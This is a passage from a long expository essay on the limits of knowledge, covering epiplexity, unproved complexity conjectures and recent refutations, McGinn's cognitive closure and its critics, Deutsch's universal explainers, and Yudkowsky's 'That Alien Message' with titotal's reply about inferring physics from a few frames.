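The epiplexity is the length of the program with the smallest total. That program's log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that looks random to this observer.

A string that alternates 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a short one that gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1. Pictures of animals have more epiplexity, because a program that describes them well has to capture shapes and textures. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, pseudorandom strings have nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. An observer with enough time to search through the seeds could replace the million random-looking bits with a short program and a 128-bit seed.

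The measure is meant to resolve three apparent paradoxes in information theory, one of which concerns order. In Shannon's theory, learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X. But if X is a pair of large primes and Y is their product, computing Y from X takes one multiplication, while nobody has published a practical way to compute X from Y on an ordinary computer. Language models also learn English better reading it forwards than backwards.

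The best model of data from a simple process can contain more structure than the process itself. In the Game of Life, for example, a program that describes the objects on the grid can be much longer than the game's rules.

The paradox most closely related to computational limits is about creating information, which the data processing inequality seems to forbid. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, seems to have learned a great deal from almost nothing, since it started with only the rules and came to play better than any human.

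In the lamp example, the agent that can't factor 8,051 in time expects to lose 1 bit. If a friend with more time writes "83 × 97" on the card, the expected loss falls to 0.469 bits. An unbounded reasoner would gain nothing from the note, because the number already determines its factors. The data processing inequality compares what an unbounded reasoner could get from the data and from the conclusion, so it doesn't prevent a hurried agent from getting more from the conclusion than from the data.

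The inequality still limits what computation can discover. AlphaZero could learn to play chess well from the rules alone because they determine which moves win, but it could not have learned from them who won the 1972 world championship.

Epiplexity is hard to measure because nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks. As a network learns, its loss falls towards a final level, and the area between the loss curve and that level gives a rough estimate of how much structure the network absorbed. Nobody has yet proved that data with a lot of epiplexity exist. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which is far slower than it appears to grow in some natural data.

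### Most computational limits are conjectures

The proof that nobody can break a one-time pad covers every possible method. Such proofs are rare for computational limits. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no polynomial-time method can always tell who wins at chess on ever larger boards. But nobody has proved that modern ciphers are secure or that small planted cliques are hard to find.

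Even P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check cannot be solved quickly, is unproved. In November 2026, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues still listed it as an assumption in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Proving it would not show that ciphers are safe, because P ≠ NP is about the hardest cases of a problem and a cipher needs nearly all its keys to be hard to find. Cryptographers need *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Pseudorandom generators exist only if one-way functions do, and *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) calls the existence of one-way functions a "widely-believed assumption".

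Researchers support such conjectures by showing that whole families of methods fail. For planted cliques, one family is tests based on simple counts, such as the number of triangles in the network. Wein argues that these tests tend to match the best known algorithms for problems of this style, so their failure on cliques well below √n is a reason to think finding such cliques really is hard.

This kind of evidence can mislead, though. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe a problem of finding a pattern in p dimensions where one family of methods needs at least p³ samples, but an efficient method outside the family needs only about p². With p = 100, that is about 10,000 samples instead of at least a million. A more general conjecture held that when simple counts fail on a noisy, symmetric problem, all fast methods fail. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree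 Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted one version of it, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the standard version with examples where simple counts fail but another fast test succeeds. Neither result provides a faster way to find planted cliques, but both weaken the general argument that none exists.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two of the most widely used assumptions about how hard problems are to compute. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Textbook methods take about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second. The 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could lower the first exponent, and researchers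 had assumed the same about the second. The paper lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and later verified the main results in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Researchers had spent years showing how to convert one hard problem into another. Both 3SUM and shortest paths, for example, can be converted into a problem about finding triangles in a sparse network. As long as 3SUM and shortest paths seemed hard, this was evidence that the triangle problem was hard too, and many came to see it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. But a conversion also makes it possible to solve the first problem by solving the second. When Claude found a faster method for a version of the triangle problem, the old conversions therefore gave faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. Claude's method adapts a 1982 algorithm for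 multiplying matrices so that it skips unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other algorithms, without success.

For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², even before counting the new method's overheads. The list would need about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers for the saving to reach 50%.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved in the same month. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but according to the hypothesis, the number of steps for any method grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

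Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on an older, weaker hypothesis, which amounts to saying that no method can get the exponent down to n^0.99, or to n raised to any other power below 1. They show that many of the results that relied on the stronger hypothesis survive with an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated how many variables a problem would need before Anthropic's algorithm beat the best earlier ones. Even after his improvements, the estimate for general 3SAT is about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down such a problem.

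These refutations changed the theory but barely changed the practical limits. Other discoveries have changed those limits more. An AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, still takes exponential time but roughly halves the bits of security, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). If an attack did the same to a 128-bit cipher, the 10-trillion-year search would take about 18 seconds on the same computer.

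A problem can be hard because no fast method exists or because nobody has found one. A far more capable reasoner would be limited only by the first reason, but for most problems we don't know which one applies.

### Limits for every possible computer

Suppose an answer is in the data but no physically possible computer could work it out. Calling this limit cognitive may seem strange, since no mind that could exist would do better.

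Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, doesn't rule out a search through all 2¹²⁸ keys. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a search that erased one bit per key would need at least 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what the world uses in half a day. A real computer would need vastly more.

For a 256-bit key, the minimum energy needed to try every key exceeds what you would get by converting a billion suns entirely into energy. This bound has loopholes, at least in principle. A computer that never erased anything would escape it, and a quantum computer could find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps. A cleverer attack might not have to search through the keys at all. To show that a limit binds every possible computer, you would usually have to prove that no such shortcut exists, and nobody has proved this for ciphers.

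Using the unbounded reasoner as the standard would overestimate what a superhuman codebreaker could do. A well-designed cipher with a 256-bit key may be safe from any intelligence that could exist, so calling the limit cognitive does not mean that greater intelligence would overcome it. It helps to specify how much computation an agent has, as the definition of epiplexity does with its time limit T.

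But the word "informational" would fit worse, because an agent that can't work out the answer can still use the data to recognize it. If someone gives you the right key, you can decrypt the message and see that it makes sense. If someone names the 40 members of a planted clique, you can confirm the answer by checking only 780 pairs. But if someone tells you how many hairs Caesar had, you can't use Suetonius to check whether the number is exactly right.

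## Ideas that a kind of mind may be unable to form

Being told the answer can overcome a computational limit but may not overcome a conceptual one. If you tell a dog that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and therefore not prime, the dog learns nothing, because it can't form the idea of a prime number.

The term *cognitive closure* comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. A monkey may grasp things that a rat can't, and we grasp things that a monkey can't, such as electrons. Electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them, and McGinn thinks nothing in the idea of reality guarantees that we can grasp all of it.

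The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve in principle, and *mysteries*, which they are not. In his view, people do science with a particular biological faculty that must have limits, and whatever makes us good at some subjects may make us bad at others. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection tends not to produce abilities beyond what reproduction requires, and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children (reported in *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020).

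Jerry Fodor argued more broadly, without relying on evolution, that any finite mind has built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts it cannot have. He called the idea of a mind without such bounds incoherent. If he was right, alien and artificial minds would also have thoughts they could not form, though perhaps different ones from ours, and the unbounded reasoner could only be a standard of comparison.

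Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that it makes sense to talk about things we cannot conceive of. He imagines people who never get past a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem, and if the rest of us did not exist, nobody would. But a philosopher among them could correctly suspect that the world had features they could not understand, without being able to name one. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position compared with some higher kind of being.

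### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Nagel's story shows that there could be facts we are unable to conceive of, but it doesn't identify a question that is closed to us. McGinn thinks he has found one, which is how the brain produces conscious experience. His argument has six steps:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. People could arrive at a concept of P only by introspection, by perceiving the brain, or by inference from what they perceive there.
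3. Introspection cannot supply it.
4. Perception cannot supply it.
5. Inference from perception cannot supply it.
6. Human minds are therefore closed to P.

McGinn believes in P because the alternatives are to accept a miracle or to treat the link between brain and mind as a fact with no explanation. He argues that we assume some natural process led from lifeless matter to living things, and that we should assume the same about consciousness.

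Through introspection you can notice a pain but not how it depends on your neurons, and McGinn thinks that no amount of careful attention would change this. He also argues that a general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. To understand that explanation, we would need a concept of the experience, and he holds that people can form such concepts only for the kinds of experience they have themselves.

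If you look into a living brain, you can see its shape and color but not what its owner is feeling. McGinn asks readers to think of anything they might perceive there that would help them understand how the brain gives rise to the feeling, and predicts that they will fail. He says that the senses present things laid out in space, and that no arrangement of parts in space seems to be the right sort of thing to explain an experience.

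Scientists often infer things they can't perceive, as when they reached the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of the objects they could see. But applying this method to the brain yields only the idea of smaller pieces of brain. McGinn thinks less restricted kinds of inference fail too, because we need only physical causes to explain physical data about the brain. Consciousness is not among those data, so nothing in them would lead us to the property that explains consciousness.

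The true theory of consciousness might be quite simple. Consciousness seems to have appeared early in evolution, before language, and McGinn suspects that we fail to explain it because of the type of problem it is, not its size. Larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He can just about imagine a mind that thought about brains and experiences as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, and such a mind might find the answer easily.

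His remark about numbers weakens the argument, though. If people can form mathematical concepts that do not come from perception or introspection, the second step leaves out a source of ideas. Physicists have used such concepts to describe things that are not small copies of anything visible, such as the quantum state of an electron.

The argument also considers the two kinds of evidence mostly one at a time, but scientists can combine them. They can record a volunteer's brain while the volunteer reports seeing red. The combined data include consciousness, and P might enter science as whatever explains the correlation. McGinn doubts that concepts drawn from either kind of evidence could link the brain to consciousness, but he does not show that a new concept has to come from only one of them.

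In *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, Işıkgil (2017) reports an objection from the philosopher Erhan Demircioğlu that McGinn's reasons for closure conflict with his claim that a natural solution exists. Işıkgil sees no contradiction. A person can have grounds for thinking that a locked box contains something without being able to say what it is, but those grounds have to come from something other than looking inside. McGinn's grounds are his general conviction that nature contains no miracles.

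### Can we understand a question and not its answer?

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) did not find the example of the monkey convincing. A monkey can't understand physicists' answers about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People, however, do understand the question about consciousness. Dennett asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands some question and definitely could not understand its answer.

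Uriah Kriegel used this to argue that no such creature is possible, as Bevandić (2017) explains in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*. You understand the question "What is John's weight?" only if you know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Kriegel holds that the set of possible answers defines a question. If we could not conceive of any possible solution to the problem of consciousness, we could not fully grasp the problem or tell it apart from others. Since we can, he concludes, we are not closed to its solution.

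This seems to ask too much. In 1800 an astronomer could ask what keeps the sun hot, and nobody alive had the idea of nuclear fusion. Kriegel might answer that the astronomer had a rough idea of what would count as a solution, namely some very long-lasting source of heat. But we have an equally rough idea of a solution for consciousness, namely some property of the brain that makes its connection with experience intelligible. If a rough idea is enough, McGinn's position survives. If it is not, the astronomer did not understand the question about the sun, which is hard to believe. (The astronomer's successors did learn about fusion, so the example does not show that anyone is permanently closed to anything.)

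In *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, Demircioğlu (2016) defends McGinn, whom he criticizes elsewhere. He separates linguistic from non-linguistic closure and argues that the analogy with animals still holds for the non-linguistic kind. For example, a dog that has wound its lead around a lamppost clearly has a problem, even though it can't put the question into words, and it may never grasp the solution.

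Dennett also argues from language. Chomsky and Fodor both held that people can parse, and so presumably understand, an unlimited number of sentences. If some sentence states the solution to the problem of consciousness, Dennett asks why we couldn't understand it. An obvious reply is that parsing a sentence is not enough to understand it. A nine-year-old can identify the subject of "Energy curves spacetime" without knowing what the sentence means. But most nine-year-olds can go on to learn what it means, because teachers can explain new words using familiar ones, pictures and practice. Dennett's argument works if every idea can be reached by steps like these from ideas we already have, and McGinn's works if some cannot, but neither philosopher proves that his condition holds.

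### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood. In the main passage, quoted in the online forum discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

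Deutsch distinguishes two things Rees might mean. If our brains lack speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no amount of automation could supply, part of the world cannot be explained at all. Deutsch considers this an appeal to the supernatural, and says that anyone willing to accept it had no reason to give up the Greek myths.

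Much of the support for the argument comes from the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Its fixed structure therefore limits what it can compute only in ways that limit every computer, whereas Fodor says the structure of every mind restricts it to certain tasks. Deutsch thinks there is a similar threshold for explanation, with chimpanzees below it and people above it, so we can't infer our own limits from the chimpanzee's. He guesses that any true artificial intelligence would also be a general-purpose explainer, which might think much faster than we do but could not have an idea that we were unable, even in principle, to form.

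If Deutsch is right, every apparent conceptual limit on people is a computational one. There is a good case that he is right about prediction. Suppose an alien forecasts earthquakes using an idea that no human can form. If its thinking is a physical process that a computer can simulate, people could run the alien's program and get the same forecasts. They could even find the program without the alien's help or its idea, because a machine that tests every possible program in order of length would eventually reach it. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, so without the right idea the search could be hopeless.

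A chessboard puzzle shows how an idea can replace a search. Two opposite corners are removed, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighboring squares. You could try every arrangement and find that none works. Or you could notice that each domino covers one black square and one white square, while opposite corners have the same color. Removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Someone who never thinks of using the colors can still get the right answer by trying every arrangement, but it takes far more work.

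Deutsch's case is weaker for understanding. One commenter in the forum discussion points out that a kindergartner could carry out every step of a calculation in logic and have no idea what it was for. People could likewise run the alien's program by hand without understanding it. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but this does not guarantee that it will come up with the program itself, and explainers have to create their explanations. Another commenter notes that if there were an idea no human could think of, no human could offer it as a counterexample.

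It is also not clear that an explanation we can't grasp would be supernatural. McGinn's theory of P would be ordinary science to a mind that could grasp it, just as the theory of electrons is ordinary science to us although chimpanzees can't learn it. Deutsch is right that we should not believe in a particular hidden explanation merely because nobody can check it. That is a reason to keep looking for explanations, but it doesn't show that we will always find them.

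### Calculating what nobody can picture

McGinn's critics also accuse him of confusing two kinds of failure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory of something from grasping that theory intuitively. The medieval picture of the sun circling the earth is easy to grasp, but false. We can also work out truths about things we can't picture. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, as they picture a cube. But it has 16 corners with 4 edges meeting at each, and every edge joins two corners, so it must have 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

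Quantum mechanics is a more important case. Physicists describe a particle as being in a *superposition* of two places, which people often paraphrase as being in both at once. Nobody finds this easy to imagine, yet the theory of how electrons interact with light predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism correctly to about one part in a trillion. This success would be very hard to explain if people were closed to the quantum world in the sense of lacking a true theory of it. McGinn himself counts quantum theory as within human reach. Vlerick and Boudry therefore ask why we could not have a theory of consciousness that we can use and test but that never feels satisfying.

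Their criticism is only partly fair to the 1989 article, which argues that people could not form the concept of P in the first place. It even suggests that if God gave us P, we would no longer be puzzled. But part of the argument relies on our failure to imagine anything in the brain that would remove the mystery. Quantum mechanics shows that such failures are poor evidence, because before 1900 nobody could have imagined an observation that would lead a reasonable physicist to superposition.

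Physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world. Several interpretations give the same predictions for every experiment anyone can perform, so for now the disagreement is a matter of missing data. People can understand the interpretations but can't find out which of them is true.

Boudry and colleagues argue that we should ask what people can understand with tools and each other's help, not what an unaided brain can understand. No climate scientist could work out the behavior of the atmosphere without mathematics and computers, and probably no physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though physicists do collectively. Writing extends memory, instruments turn things we can't sense into things we can, and people can keep combining these aids in new ways with no obvious end. If there is a limit, they expect science to become gradually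 slower and more expensive as it approaches, without ever stopping abruptly. They also argue that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to solving it.

Nobody could meet that demand, but the optimists couldn't show that some combination will always work either. Past successes don't settle the matter, because they include only the questions our aids could answer.

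An aid can also improve predictions without giving its user the idea behind them. Suppose someone hides food under a bowl only when the number of dots on it is prime, and a machine lights a lamp beside each such bowl. A dog could soon learn to find the food every time. By the measure used for forecasts, the dog would no longer have a cognitive limit, but it would understand prime numbers no better than before and could never have built the machine. People usually build their own aids and can ask how they work, which is why Deutsch thinks we are not like the dog. But a machine might give us reliable answers based on ideas we could not learn from it, which would put us in much the same position as the dog.

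A proof that is too long to read is a different case. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to solve a problem about sums like 3² + 4² = 5². They showed that you can color the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers related in this way all have the same color, but you can't do this once you include 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a person would need about 250,000 years to read it at 25 characters a second without a break. Every step is elementary, so the obstacle is the amount of computation. Even a reader who finished might still wonder why no coloring works once 7,825 is included. There may be no short explanation, or there may be an idea nobody has thought of that would shorten the proof, as the colors do for the dominoes.

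### What is missing in the case of consciousness

More data can settle some questions about consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories about which brain activity accompanies conscious experience. The theories' supporters agreed on predictions in advance, and the researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Better recordings may eventually show which human brain activity accompanies conscious experience.

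Other questions may stay open for lack of data. We can't ask an octopus what it sees, as we can a person. Two theories could make the same predictions about every human report but different ones about the octopus, and no one knows how to check which is right.

Even a complete record of every neuron and every report might not explain why any of this activity comes with experience, and nobody can name an observation that would settle the question. McGinn thinks we lack a concept that we cannot get. A more hopeful view is that we have yet to invent it. Dennett thinks people have already invented the right kind of concept. McGinn asked for a level of description between experience and the physical parts of the brain, and Dennett answers that cognitive scientists supply this when they describe the brain's software.

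The question may also be badly put. Vlerick and Boudry compare it with asking how an eternal soul enters a mortal body. If there is no such soul, neither more evidence nor a new concept will produce an answer, and we need to find the mistake in the question. Many people find this hard to accept about consciousness because nothing seems more certain to them than that they have experiences.

The evidence doesn't strongly favor any one of these diagnoses, because people would be baffled in much the same way whether they could never form the concept they needed, had not yet thought of it, or had asked a confused question. McGinn has described a real possibility, but the inference from "we have not formed this concept" to "we cannot form it" relies on an account of how people form concepts that leaves out mathematics. In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he extends closure to many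 other subjects, including knowledge, goodness and beauty, and admits that the explanations offered for closure so far are "not very impressive".

### Theories that nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford describes the problem of *unconceived alternatives*, which are ideas that people could form but have not. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they can think of. This is reliable only if they have thought of the true theory or something close to it. Stanford argues that in the past they often had not, and that they repeatedly missed theories that later scientists accepted and that the evidence of the time supported as well as the theories they accepted.

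One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and produce similar parts in the offspring, so that the parent's body shapes the child's. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that the two bodies might instead develop from a shared stock of hereditary material, although his cousin Francis Galton soon proposed a theory of this kind.

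An honest Bayesian can set aside some probability for theories that nobody has thought of, but can't say how well those theories predict the evidence. Suppose scientists give theories A and B prior probabilities of 40% each and keep 20% for "something else". They then observe a result that had a 20% chance if A is true and a 1% chance if B is true. Their confidence in A should depend on a number that they have no way of calculating:

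| Chance of the result under "something else" | A | B | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| 100% | 28% | 1% | 70% |

The evidence still favors A over B by a factor of 20 in every row, but we can't tell from it whether A is probably true.

Some critics reply that science now has far more people looking for alternatives than it did in Darwin's day. Stanford has answered that modern funding and peer review may discourage them from straying far from accepted theories. In any case, his examples don't support McGinn's pessimism, because he could only collect them after somebody had thought of the missing theory. They show that people can go for a long time without an idea they are able to form, usually without noticing.

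### Recognizing a conceptual limit from the inside

An agent that lacks an idea can't easily check whether thinking more would help, because it doesn't know what it would be thinking about. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* raises the hope that we could find the limits of our own minds from within and then set aside the questions beyond them. No one has done this, and to be sure that an idea was beyond us, we would need to know a good deal about it.

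One sign that the limit is in the data is that people can name the observation they are missing. We know, for example, what would have told us how many hairs Caesar had. If no one can describe an observation that would settle a question, it is more likely that we lack a concept or have asked the question badly. But this sign can mislead us because, as *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out, we cannot carry out an experiment that we cannot think of. The measurement that would settle a question may be easy to make but look pointless to scientists who lack the right idea, and they may then blame missing data.

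Stronger evidence comes from someone who does better with the same data. If a person or a machine keeps making good predictions from records that no one else could use, the limit was cognitive. Whether it was also conceptual depends on whether others can learn the method. If the successful forecaster can explain it and others come to use it with understanding, they lacked the idea but were not closed to it. If they never manage to learn it, even after long effort, it is more likely that they are closed to it. When every method fails, we learn much less, because the data may not contain the needed information or the methods may all miss the same thing.

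The physicist David Wolpert asks whether we may lack whole forms of thought. He suspects that his dog cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food comes from processed rocks, according to an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) distinguishes things we cannot know from things we cannot even conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled animal, has no concept of a question. We may be just as completely missing something else that is as basic to understanding the world as questions are.

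Wolpert is also suspicious of how well human mathematics seems to suit the universe. All our mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols, much like sentences in human language. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this format could capture all of reality, and that we may think it does only because we can't see what it leaves out.

There are more real numbers than finite strings, so no system of notation can give every real number its own name. But any finite set of measurements or predictions can be written as a finite string, so an agent that only wanted to forecast what its instruments will show would never need anything else. If Wolpert's worry is justified, we are more likely to be missing understanding than predictions that no formula could express.

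He suggests that we might get past our limits by meeting an alien intelligence, or by building a computer that could investigate what we cannot comprehend. Such a mind might teach us its ideas, which would show that we had been able to grasp them all along. If it could not, we might still be able to test its forecasts. If they proved accurate, we would have good reason to think that it understood something, even if we never learned what it was.

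## How much could be inferred from very little data

A mind that could form every idea would still need evidence to choose among them. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a short story and an accompanying argument to make the case that such a mind would need surprisingly little.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, and each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record the changes as a string of bits. The first 32 bits differ from the next 32 in only 7 places, where random bits would differ in about 16, and after 16,384 bits the message roughly repeats. These regularities suggest a grid 512 cells wide, with four 8-bit numbers in each cell. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits,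 which take about seven weeks to arrive.

Scientists then have ten years to study it. Two theories survive. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a pattern that develops by fixed rules, like the Game of Life. To guard against theories that merely fit the data their inventors have already seen, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. A second grid arrives and shows the same objects slightly moved, which refutes the Game of Life theory. The third shows how the motion is changing, and physicists have to revise their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

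The senders are not very intelligent. Within three of their days, humanity works out their psychology, gets into their computer network and starts building machines in their world. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the senders stand for us, and the civilization that has ten years for every frame stands for a superintelligent AI.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using his sensory data efficiently. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that it might guess relativity from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

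The story can't support these claims, because its author decided what the grid contained and chose laws for the senders' world that people could find. Support for the claims has to come from the theory of ideal inference.

### Every program, weighted by its length

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can deduce. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a total probability of q. If a 1 arrives you eliminate the other hypotheses, whose share is 1 − q, and if a 0 arrives you eliminate q. The average is

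q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than one half. A surprising bit can do more. If q is 1%, a 1 eliminates 99% of the probability, but this happens only once in a hundred cases and the average is about 2%. A bit that you could have predicted from earlier ones eliminates nothing.

This limit still allows an agent to infer a lot. If a program of a few thousand bits can express the laws of physics, the four million bits of the first grid are far more than enough to identify them, provided enough of those bits carry information about them.

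Ray Solomonoff turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in the 1960s. *Solomonoff induction* treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis, namely that the data are the beginning of that program's output. A program of L bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit of length halves its weight. This is a *simplicity prior*, a precise version of Occam's razor. The probability of a string x is then

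M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, the reasoner discards every program that has already made a mistake and lets the rest vote according to their weights. (The programs have to be written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.)

If a program of L bits generates the data, its predictions are always right, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−L). The total log loss, log₂(1/M(x)), therefore never exceeds L bits, however long the data continue. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to that loss, so in a world that a 10,000-bit program could generate, the reasoner would guess wrong at most 10,000 times. If the world is partly random, a similar bound applies to the extra loss compared with someone who knew the true odds from the start.

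Nobody can run this method, because no general procedure can tell which programs will produce more output and which will run forever without producing any. A short proof rules out any workaround. Suppose some program could calculate Solomonoff's predictions. A slightly longer program could then use it to find the less likely next bit, output that bit, and repeat. The predictor's loss would be at least one bit at every step, so its total loss would grow without limit. But the string comes from a program of finite length, and the total loss can't exceed that length. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate the predictions. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimates of M(x) will rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close they are.

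Solomonoff induction can therefore serve as a model of an unbounded reasoner, but not as a design for a machine. The smallest programs that draw a three-dimensional scene are about 64 bytes long. If every atom in the observable universe tested a billion programs a second for 100 billion years, together they would get through only the programs of up to about 44 bytes. A physically possible mind would need good ideas instead of testing every program. Yudkowsky's example is Bernhard Riemann, who worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it.

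### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known reply came in 2023 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. In titotal's reading, Yudkowsky means that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of a superintelligence's list of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of some grass would make general relativity fairly likely.

titotal agrees that the equations are short and that the first images would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle move farther than those near its edges, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the other. A superintelligence could guess from this that it was looking at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that objects can speed up.

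After that, the frames begin to repeat information from earlier ones. titotal asks how much the 21st frame adds to the first 20, and the 2,001st to the first 2,000. If each frame is an equally noisy measurement of one fixed quantity, such as the apple's acceleration, they add about 0.035 bits and 0.0004 bits. A small webcam image contains about 7 million bits, but nearly all of them describe things like the apple's skin and the camera's noise. A better camera doesn't necessarily help, since even a 400-megapixel camera records nothing useful with the lens cap on.

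The signals that would support Newton's theory are also very weak. According to Newton, any two apples attract each other, yet in a video of two apples falling side by side they come no closer. titotal calculates how small the attraction is for apples of 0.1 kg half a meter apart. Several of the figures in the reply need correcting:

| Quantity | Original figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons |
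| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometers | 1.3 nanometers |
| Time until they collide, if nothing else acts on them | 5 days | 30 hours |
| Part of the turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory leaves unexplained, per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

The main error was to give the acceleration the same value as the force, without dividing by the apple's mass. (The figure of 38 arcseconds is the first estimate, made by Urbain Le Verrier in 1859.) The corrections make the attraction between the apples easier to detect, but it is still far too weak to detect on video. If a pixel covers a millimeter, 1.3 nanometers is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes an apple more than 7 billion times as hard as the other apple's gravity pulls it. Averaging thousands of videos might not help, because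 air flowing around two apples could push them together, and that error would be the same in every video. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but only with balls of about 160 kg and apparatus built for the purpose.

Many other theories fit the video too. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might speed up downwards by nature. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to suppose an unseen body at least 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture, with its center millions of times farther away. The pictures also might not show a physical world. titotal's images of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

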